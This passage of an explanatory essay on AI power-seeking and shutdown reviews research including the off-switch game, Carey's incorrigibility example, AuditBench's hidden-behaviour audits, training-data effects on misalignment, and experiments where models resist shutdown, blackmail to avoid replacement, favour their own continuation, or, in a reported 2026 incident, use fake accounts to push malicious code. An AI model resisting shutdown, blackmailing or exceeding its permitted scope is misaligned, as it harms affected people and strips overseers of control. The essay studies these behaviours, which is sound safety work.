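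The orderings become more useful if the AI has a chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An AI with that much power could get nearly everything any other situation could offer, so differences between observers' credences about its goals matter less. Tarsney allows for exceptions where the AI's prospects are already very good or where seeking power would mean giving up a lot. If future AIs have many competitors and nobody can hope for anything like absolute power, observers may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about what those AIs will do.

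### Whether the disagreement matters

If POWER summarises what an observer expects, the developer and the outsider don't disagree about what POWER is. They made forecasts from different evidence, and both forecasts can be reasonable. They would contradict each other if one said the AI will go left and the other said it will go right, but each only gave a probability of going right, one 0.10 and the other 0.67.

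The disagreement is a bigger problem if POWER is supposed to be a property of the situation, because the left-hand state can't have both more and less of the same property than the right-hand state. One way out is to treat POWER as a relation between a state and a goal distribution. Similarly, whether Oslo is more expensive than Rome depends on what a household buys, and two households can rank the cities differently without either being wrong. If everything cost more in Oslo, every household would rank it as more expensive. In the same way, if one state's options include all of the other's, it has at least as much POWER under every goal distribution.

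This makes the claims consistent but weakens them. "The right-hand state has more POWER relative to the outsider's credences" is not a warning to the developer, and it would be a mistake to quote the outsider's figure as a fact about what the AI could gain by going right.

Another solution is to fix the distribution by convention, for example by giving all the outcomes equal weight. The developer can then say that the right-hand state has more power, because it allows for more outcomes, and that this AI will nevertheless go left. People talk about human power in the same way when they say that a large inheritance gives a monk the power to do many things, even if everyone who knows the monk expects the money to go to charity. Power defined this way fits the everyday idea better than the developer's 0.90 does, and it is useful for judging what an AI could do if its goal turned out to be different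 from the one intended. But it doesn't predict what the AI will do unless we also know whether the AI has any use for that power.

Many arguments about AI risk rely on both meanings of "powerful". Their proponents call a situation powerful because an AI in it could do a great deal, and then expect the AI to seek it out. This inference looks automatic to an outsider who gives the AI's possible goals equal credence, because the outsider uses the same weights to measure power and to predict behaviour. The developer uses different weights for each, and so needs evidence about the AI's goal to make the inference.

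### What investigators with different tools find

Real developers and outsiders don't start with neat lists of three goals, and finding out what a model tends to do is difficult even with good access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how much different kinds of access help. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Half the versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. They also trained every version not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method.

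The investigator was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After each investigation it listed ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. They ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
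|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and a helper model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations from an automated auditing system | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The models were the same in every row, so the differences come from what the investigator could see and how it used it. Investigators with access to a model's internal workings did no better than those with the best text-only tools. The tool that was supposed to make the target more honest made the investigator perform considerably worse. An unhelpful tool shouldn't hurt an ideal reasoner, which could ignore it. Tarsney cites a theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. But the investigator had a limited amount of text to work with. Sheshadri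 and colleagues also found that investigators sometimes used tools too little, mistook noise for evidence or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess.

Investigators with different evidence also tended to find different behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs, those with the conversation summaries discovered that a model deferred too readily to its users, compared with 17 runs for those with chat alone. But the summaries made a hidden concern with animal welfare harder to find, and the number of successful runs fell from 60 to 37. Since neither group was better informed about everything, an investigator from each could reasonably finish with different lists of what a model is likely to do, as the outsider and the developer did at the fork.

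How the researchers had trained each model also affected how well the search worked. The most successful tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents. It helped much less on models that had learned it from example conversations, and hardly at all if these had also received the stronger training against confessing. A developer knows how its model was trained, so it has some idea of how much a failed search should reassure anyone, but an outsider who sees only that the search found nothing can't judge this.

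The experiment is limited as evidence about goals. The researchers implanted the hidden behaviours on purpose, and some of them, such as flattery, may be habits with no goal behind them. The investigators made guesses without giving probabilities, so the results don't show how confident they were. But the researchers knew the right answer for every model, which nobody does for a model whose tendencies arose by accident.

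### Developers, reviewers and the public

A developer doesn't always have the best view of its own model. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported worrying behaviour by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI saw this behaviour before Anthropic analysed it.

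XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when the two organisations later examined the model's behaviour in more depth, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been able to tell they were being tested. Either would explain the good results, but the good behaviour should continue in ordinary use if it came from training, and may not if it came from awareness of the test.

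In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that the company doesn't know about, is very unlikely. It gives four grounds for this: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training that these models received, and tests of the models themselves. Outsiders have little or no access to most of this evidence, and they may also combine the four grounds differently. The company says that each ground alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they support a stronger conclusion only if they don't all share the same blind spot. One possible blind spot, which the company lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

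Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. They read the internal version of the report but had no wider access to the company's data. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who reasoned just as carefully from the published report would have trusted the monitoring more.

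The reviewers also reached their conclusion for a different reason. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Observers who agree about today's model for different reasons can disagree sharply about the next one. Suppose, for illustration, that one observer thinks a model has a 1% chance of being misaligned and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, while another puts these at 25% and 2%. Both estimate a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. If both put the second probability at 50% for a more capable model, the first observer still gets 0.5% but the other gets 12.5%.

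Later reviews had much better access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. That threshold concerns models' capabilities rather than their goals, but the same problem of unequal evidence arises.

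The public can follow some of these judgements further than others. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies held back nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers can see what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasons. The evidence might not have settled the matter for them anyway. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were still very uncertain about what it meant.

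## When uncertainty about goals does change what an AI does

Developers, reviewers and members of the public act on their beliefs about AI and write them down, so those beliefs can affect AI systems. The AI's goal, beliefs and options are fixed in the five-step objection, but uncertainty can change any of them. The AI may itself be uncertain, it may learn from text in which people describe what they expect of AIs, or a worried developer may change its training or surroundings.

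### The off-switch game

In the first case, the AI itself is uncertain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action, and only the human knows how valuable it would be to them. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

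Suppose the action is worth either +1 or −1 to the human, and being switched off is worth 0. One robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to +1 and 0.4 to −1. Another is certain that the action is worth +1.

| What the robot does | Result if the action is worth +1 | Result if it is worth −1 | Expected value for the uncertain robot | Expected value for the certain robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +1 | −1 | 0.2 | 1 |
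| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the human | +1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The uncertain robot does best by waiting, because the human will stop the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The certain robot expects the human to approve, so it gains nothing by waiting. For any beliefs about the action's value $U$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting for a rational human, compared with the robot's next best choice, is

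$$\Delta=\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}.$$

The first term is the advantage of waiting over switching off (0.6 in the example), and the second is the advantage of waiting over acting at once (0.4). The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

If the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth $0.6-e$ to the uncertain robot and $1-e$ to the certain one. The certain robot therefore stops waiting if it expects any mistakes, while the uncertain robot keeps waiting at error rates of up to 40%. Sometimes a robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

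Suppose instead that the 0.6 and 0.4 are an observer's probabilities, and the robot is certain of +1. The observer would like the robot to wait, because the observer values waiting at 0.6 and acting at once at only 0.2. But the observer's uncertainty gives the robot no reason to wait. Nor would any robot gain by waiting in a crowd of a thousand, of which 600 are certain of +1 and 400 are certain of −1. Their beliefs average out to those of the uncertain robot, but the 600 can act and the 400 can switch themselves off. Thorstad remarks that the probabilities in the power-seeking theorems are the agent's own, and this difference is why it would matter if one took that remark literally.

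Even the AI's own uncertainty about its goals doesn't change what it does unless it can learn more about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent in an ordinary Markov decision process can replace all the reward functions it thinks possible with their average and behave the same way. Without a human to consult, the uncertain robot acts just like one that is sure the action is worth 0.2. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.1, so the robot would still have no reason to wait. The robot waits because it can learn about the action's value from the human's decision.

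### The same uncertainty can favour avoiding shutdown

Where the information comes from also matters, as the fork with three outcomes shows. Suppose an AI has a credence of 1/3 that its goal is S, and the same for A and B, and will learn its goal just before it reaches the second junction. Going left is worth 1/3 to it and going right is worth 2/3, so it goes right. A thousand such AIs would all go right, including those that then discover they wanted S, whereas only about 667 of the thousand AIs that knew their goals went right. The AI now goes right because the state on the right has more POWER than the state on the left, calculated with the AI's own credences.

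So uncertainty about its goal can lead an AI to avoid shutdown. If it could ask a human at the first junction, it would wait for the answer and then take the correct road every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. With another source of information, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide. In the example, doing so would be worth 0.6 if the other source were perfectly reliable, which is more than waiting for a human who sometimes errs.

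A robot with no idea what its customers want is not much use to them, so making it as uncertain as possible is a poor design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who has done market research and knows how much the value of a robot's action varies between customers. Each customer also gives the robot a rough indication of the action's value to them. The robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches what this evidence supports. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and an underconfident one gets less done. The designer's credences affect the robot's behaviour here only because the designer has copied them into the robot.

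Researchers have built assistants on this principle. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes one called AssistanceZero, which helps people in the video game Minecraft while allowing for more than $10^{400}$ goals they might have.

### Carey's criticism

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the off-switch result depends on the designers setting up the robot's beliefs correctly. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a wider class of games in which an AI tries to maximise a reward function that only the human fully knows.

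In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth $2-52\theta$. The number $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows $\theta$ and tells the robot what to do. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the value of the risky action as $2+52\theta$. This faulty robot doesn't know $\theta$ either, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human says about $\theta$ can change its choice.

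Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. The result in those cases is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise the average by at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever instructions they give.

The faulty robot has the same credences about $\theta$ as one that works properly. It has no doubt about the sign. Its programmers may well have worried about bugs, but they didn't build that worry into the robot, so it did nothing to make the robot defer.

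Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which gives 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. This fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the place where the button works. Carey still argues for seeking systems whose shutdown depends on one small component that people can check, rather than on the whole reward function and all the starting beliefs being right. Carey and Everitt later defined obedience in *Human Control* (2023) without mentioning the AI's uncertainty. An AI is obedient if it would certainly shut down if the instruction were set to "shut down", for whatever reason.

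The main reply comes from Adam Gleave, who advised on the blog post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. (Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.) Gleave calls Carey's case a real problem but says that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some methods are more fragile than others. As far as Gleave knows, the researchers behind CIRL never believed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. Gleave also doubts that strict corrigibility is desirable, because nobody wants an assistant that asks for approval before every minor action. An assistant that asks only when it is really unsure would be better, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. A commenter on the same post mentions standard ways to make a wrong model less harmful, such as having the AI consider many models.

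Hadfield-Menell took a similar position in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), describing an experiment in which a person repeatedly told a robot which of ten actions to take. When the researchers hid features that mattered to the person, a robot that weighed up each order could disobey in the very first round and end up "confidently wrong". Extra features that didn't matter were harmless, because the robot eventually ruled them out. Hadfield-Menell concluded that a robot should weigh up orders when its designers have a good idea of what matters, as they might with a self-driving car. Otherwise it should obey, at least for a long initial period.

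This is a fair defence of what the original paper claimed, but it doesn't answer Carey's point. People mainly need an off switch when something else has already gone wrong, and the fault may be in the robot's beliefs.

Deference can also fail without a programming error. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers a game of 100 rounds in which one action is worth −1 and another is worth +1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down, the robot does better by staying on and proposing the other action. Letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this, but asking takes the human's time. In the example with 0.6 and 0.4, the robot would stop asking if that time were worth more than the 0.4 gained by asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual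 preferences. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even though it is helping a perfectly rational human.

An AI that has learned all it can from people no longer has this reason to defer. That may be fine if its beliefs are correct, but Gleave imagines an AI that is wrongly convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person begs for chocolate, the AI assumes they are reluctant to admit liking such a plain flavor.

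### Expectations in the training data

The second route starts with people's beliefs about AI. Language models learn from text written by people, including predictions that AIs will deceive their makers or seize power. A model that then has to act as an AI may behave as those predictions describe. Turner helped to popularise this idea under the name "self-fulfilling misalignment".

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The researchers varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out using a list of terms. Two more learned from the ordinary text with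 about 1% machine-written documents added, such as news articles, research papers and plot summaries. One of these models got documents in which AIs behaved badly when the stakes were high, and the other got documents in which they behaved well.

They then asked each model to choose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would serve a wide range of goals, so the test resembles the arguments about instrumental convergence. The researchers had based the machine-written documents on some scenarios, drawn from articles and similar sources, and had held back others, drawn from textbooks.

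| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices, scenarios used for the documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect of the bad ones didn't extend to the held-out scenarios. The filter provides the best evidence that existing writing about AI does harm, but it removed neutral as well as pessimistic discussion, so we can't credit all of the improvement to removing pessimism.

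Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training to make them helpful and safe assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text too. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. They had the resources for only one training run per model, and the models were picking one of two answers, which is very different from acting badly over a long task.

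OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports less encouraging results from applying the method to a larger model. The researchers trained three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models from 2025. One copy was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good examples, another on the same number of bad ones, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, without any safety training.

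On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chats, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. When the models had to carry out tasks, the three copies' averages didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may have mattered more than whether the AIs in the documents behaved well. It also notes that the models may have read too few documents, or read them too late in training.

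In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated why the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned earlier in training from text about how AIs behave. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

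Kutasov and colleagues therefore trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. Training on a large, well-made set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of training on the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmless behaviour.

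Giving reasons also helped. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but when the AI in the examples explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit.

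Anthropic's results are compatible with OpenAI's, because the documents and the later training both differed. Kutasov and colleagues combined their documents with training in good behaviour, which OpenAI deliberately left out to isolate the effect of the documents. The Anthropic researchers don't know which features of the stories made the difference, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. The experiments show that text about AIs can change what a model does, but the effect varies greatly with the text and the training that follows.

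There is less reason to think that one person's forecast matters. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, answers the charge that its warnings could cause what they warn of. It argues that such effects usually require the text to be extremely prominent in training, with little later training to counteract it, and that its own writing is a tiny share of the training data. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, similarly advises people to keep sharing pessimistic opinions and to change how AIs are trained instead.

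Once a text is fixed, its author's beliefs also make no difference to the model. Other language models wrote Tice and colleagues' documents by following instructions, and a novelist who expects AI to go well can still write a story about a murderous computer. None of these experiments tested the effect of uncertainty itself, for example by comparing documents that describe AI takeover as certain with documents that give it a 50% probability.

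### Developers who act on their worries

A belief can also affect an AI that never reads a word about it, if the person who holds it is in a position to do something:

$$\text{credence}\;\rightarrow\;\text{developer's decision}\;\rightarrow\;\text{AI's goal, beliefs or options}\;\rightarrow\;\text{AI's action}$$

Suppose the guard in the earlier example is a barrier across the right-hand road, and the AI wants A. The developer puts the chance of its going right at 0.10 and leaves the road open, so it goes right. If the outsider, who puts that chance at 2/3, were in charge, he or she would put up the barrier and the AI would have to go left. The AI's goal is the same in both cases, but what it does depends on who is in charge and what that person believes.

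The outsider's credence affects the AI only through the barrier. A landslide in the same place would also have sent the AI left, and the AI would still go left if the outsider stopped worrying but forgot to remove the barrier. An AI that wants S would go left with or without the barrier, so nobody's credence affects what it does.

A worried developer might instead retrain the AI so that it comes to want S, or decide not to release it. Kutasov and colleagues' work began this way, when Anthropic changed its safety training after an audit of Claude Opus 4 found bad behaviour. Some of the new training consisted of documents about good AIs, so the developers' concern affected the model through text.

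This makes forecasts harder to judge. Suppose the outsider says that the AI will go right with probability 2/3, then puts up a barrier and sees it go left. The result doesn't count against the forecast, which was about an open road. A forecast that covers the developer's response has to include the chance that somebody will build the barrier.

An AI may also respond to what it thinks people believe about it. An AI that suspects its developer is watching closely might behave more carefully, even if the developer trusted it completely. The cause is then the AI's belief about the developer, which may be false.

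### What the objection has to add

None of this conflicts with the first three steps of the objection, which already allow for the AI's own uncertainty.

An observer's credence can help explain what an AI does if it helped to shape the AI's goal, beliefs or options, so it is too strong to say that it never does. The AI's choice at the barrier depends on the outsider's credence, because the barrier would not exist if the outsider had not been worried. This meets the condition for an explanation in the fourth step.

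Anyone who cites an observer's uncertainty to explain an AI's behaviour therefore has to say how that uncertainty affected the AI. If the explanation is right, an investigator should be able to find evidence of it, such as a document in the training data, a line in the code or a barrier on the road.

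## How experiments on current models separate competing explanations

Finding a barrier on the road doesn't prove that it made the AI turn left, because an AI that wants S would have gone left anyway. An investigator can test this by removing the barrier and bringing the AI back to the fork. If the AI now goes right, the barrier was the reason it went left before.

The same method can separate explanations that all fit what an AI has done so far. Suppose an AI has gone right at the original fork, where S is on the left and A and B are on the right. It may want A, want B, or have a steering fault that always turns it right. All three explanations predict that it will go right again at the same fork, but moving the outcomes would help tell them apart.

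| What the investigator changes | If the AI wants A | If the AI wants B | If the steering is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | goes right | goes right | goes right |
| Swaps A and S | goes left | goes right | goes right |
| Swaps B and S | goes right | goes left | goes right |
| Persuades the outsider that the AI wants S | goes right | goes right | goes right |

Researchers can't rearrange a real model's world this neatly, but they can change its instructions, situation or beliefs and compare how often it misbehaves. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Propensity Inference* why this comparison matters more than the rate itself. A model that resists shutdown in an elaborate scenario may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may have manipulated it into resisting, as another scenario could manipulate it into doing something else. Removing the threat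 of shutdown while keeping the rest of the scenario helps to distinguish these explanations.

### Unfinished maths problems

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit research group, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

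Palisade then told the models to allow a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task, and to 2% when Palisade told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

A model might resist shutdown to keep existing, or to finish its maths problems, which it can't do once it is off. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued for a version of the second explanation. They said the instructions left it unclear whether the maths or the shutdown mattered more, and the models chose the maths. They tested this on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each condition.

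| What the researchers changed | Runs in which Gemini accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| They told the model in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| They told it that shutdown came before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| They also told it that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped | 100% |
| They kept the original instructions but asked for shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

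The last three changes also produced full compliance in o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, over 500 runs each. The rates aren't directly comparable with Palisade's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure.

If the environment explains the behaviour, a model with almost any unfinished task has a reason to stay on until the task is done. The last row supports this. But in the third row, the model accepted the shutdown even though it prevented the model from finishing, so the situation alone doesn't explain the resistance. What the model was trying to do also mattered, as we would expect if only the AI's own goal explained its behaviour.

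The results fit a goal of finishing the task better than a goal of survival. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have had the most reason to resist when it was about to be wiped. But this part of the test is weak, because the clearer instructions had already eliminated resistance before the researchers mentioned wiping. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models might have a mild preference for survival that their instructions outweighed.

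Someone who treats arguments about power-seeking only as forecasts could have expected o3 to resist, and should have revised that forecast after reading the new instructions.

One of the Palisade researchers replied that the two groups largely agreed. Palisade had never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and like the other group, it thought they were mainly trying to finish the task. It disagreed that putting shutdown first had eliminated resistance in every model. The researcher added that people who search enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and probably one that produces it, so it matters how much they searched. Palisade had seen the resistance in roughly the second setup it tried.

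Critics of the DeepMind reply pointed out that instrumental convergence doesn't require a model to value survival for its own sake. A model that avoids shutdown only to finish its maths is treating survival as a means, and could do the same for any other task. Defenders answered that a model that takes its goals from its instructions is much less worrying than one with a lasting goal of its own, because users can tell it that shutdown comes first. Both sides can accept the experimental results, since they disagree about how dangerous a model that takes its goals from its instructions would be.

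Thorstad doubts that Palisade's study supports much concern about catastrophe. The task was harmless, and most of the shutdown resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4.

### Letting the model check who is asking

A model may also keep working because it doubts that a request to stop is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on seven newer models. They took records of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and asked each model to continue. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions with AI. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its authorised operator.

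Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. In earlier runs without the signature system, their failure rates were often much higher. The table gives four models' rates on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signatures | Failed to comply, without signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
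| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |

The signature system named a trusted operator, let the model check the signature and added a reminder about checking to every request. The reminder may have helped just by drawing attention to the request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doubt about who was asking.

Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, whereas Qwen obeyed none. A model with no way to check requests can therefore look safe in a shutdown test simply because it stops for anyone.

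Models also carried on for reasons other than doubt. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request and learned it was genuine. Some models said they wanted to finish the work first. In all three settings, failures were rarest when the request said the task had been cancelled, which fits the idea that models carry on to finish. But not every failure was resistance. In about 18% of the annotated failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the formal reply for postponing. Biyani and colleagues caution that the reasons a model gives don't establish its motive.

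### The assigned goal and the threat of replacement

Some experiments separate the effect of a model's assigned goal from the effect of a threat to the model. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up the 2025 simulations in which models resorted to blackmail, a behavior that Kutasov and colleagues later tried to train away. In the standard version, a model works for a fictional company whose new direction conflicts with the model's assigned goal, and an executive is about to replace the model.

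thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Lynch's summary of the 2025 results, which was that either pressure was sufficient to cause harmful behaviour. Models sometimes resorted to blackmail even when the replacement had exactly the same goals, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) also notes.

If a better model is about to take over the same work, an AI that cares only about the work loses nothing by being replaced. The view that the model acts only on its assigned goal and the view that the environment makes survival useful for most goals therefore both predict little blackmail in this condition. An AI that values survival for its own sake would still have a motive for blackmail.

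The AI might also not believe that its replacement shares its goals. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify this, and others reasoned that they had been good for the company and so their shutdown must be bad. Lynch's team suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup. A forecaster could raise the probability of blackmail for each pressure the AI faces without deciding between these explanations.

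Smaller models responded differently. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports a repeat of the experiment, with 100 runs of each condition.

| Pressure on the model | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict and threat of replacement | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Goal conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat of replacement only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

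These models blackmailed almost only when both pressures were present, and three others never did, even under both. The company and the emails were the same for all of them, so the environment can't explain why they differed. A forecast based on Lynch's summary would also have been wrong about how the models that blackmailed respond to a single pressure.

Järviniemi and colleagues varied goal conflict, threats and ten other features independently of one another across 11 scenarios and 23 models. As in Lynch's results, goal conflict and threats both increased the behaviour the researchers were looking for, though this behaviour was often milder than blackmail. In 92% of the cases where giving the model a goal or adding a goal conflict had a clear effect, the behaviour increased. Threats had a less consistent effect.

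Järviniemi and colleagues also varied whether the forbidden action would work. An AI that breaks rules as a means to an end should stop when breaking them is useless, but this change made little difference to the models' behavior. The researchers treat this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences and were reacting more to the prominent features of the story. The result counts only weakly against explanations based on instrumental usefulness, because the scenarios often discussed threats and goal conflicts over several paragraphs but were subtler about whether an action would work, so the models may have missed it.

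Even a large effect can have an innocent explanation. In one scenario, the newest Claude models failed to send a requested email almost exclusively when their goals conflicted with the user's. The transcripts showed that they had often stopped to ask the user for clarification.

Searching for a scenario that produces a behavior can also create a false effect. Suppose a threat has no influence on a model, and researchers try 50 versions of a threatening scenario before one produces blackmail in 20% of runs. Some of that 20% may be luck, and some may depend on the exact wording. If they then remove the threat, the rate will probably fall, and they may wrongly conclude that the threat caused the blackmail. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues developed their scenarios using random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

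In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models test scores for an AI in use and for a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the replacement, with nothing else changed. In 61% of the scenarios, GPT-5.2 recommended keeping the current system when answering as that system, but replacing it when answering as the replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 3.5% of them.

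The scores were identical in both roles, so the difference in recommendations came from the role. But a model that argues for whichever side it is asked to represent would also change its answer, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the role affects the recommendation than that the model wants to survive.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

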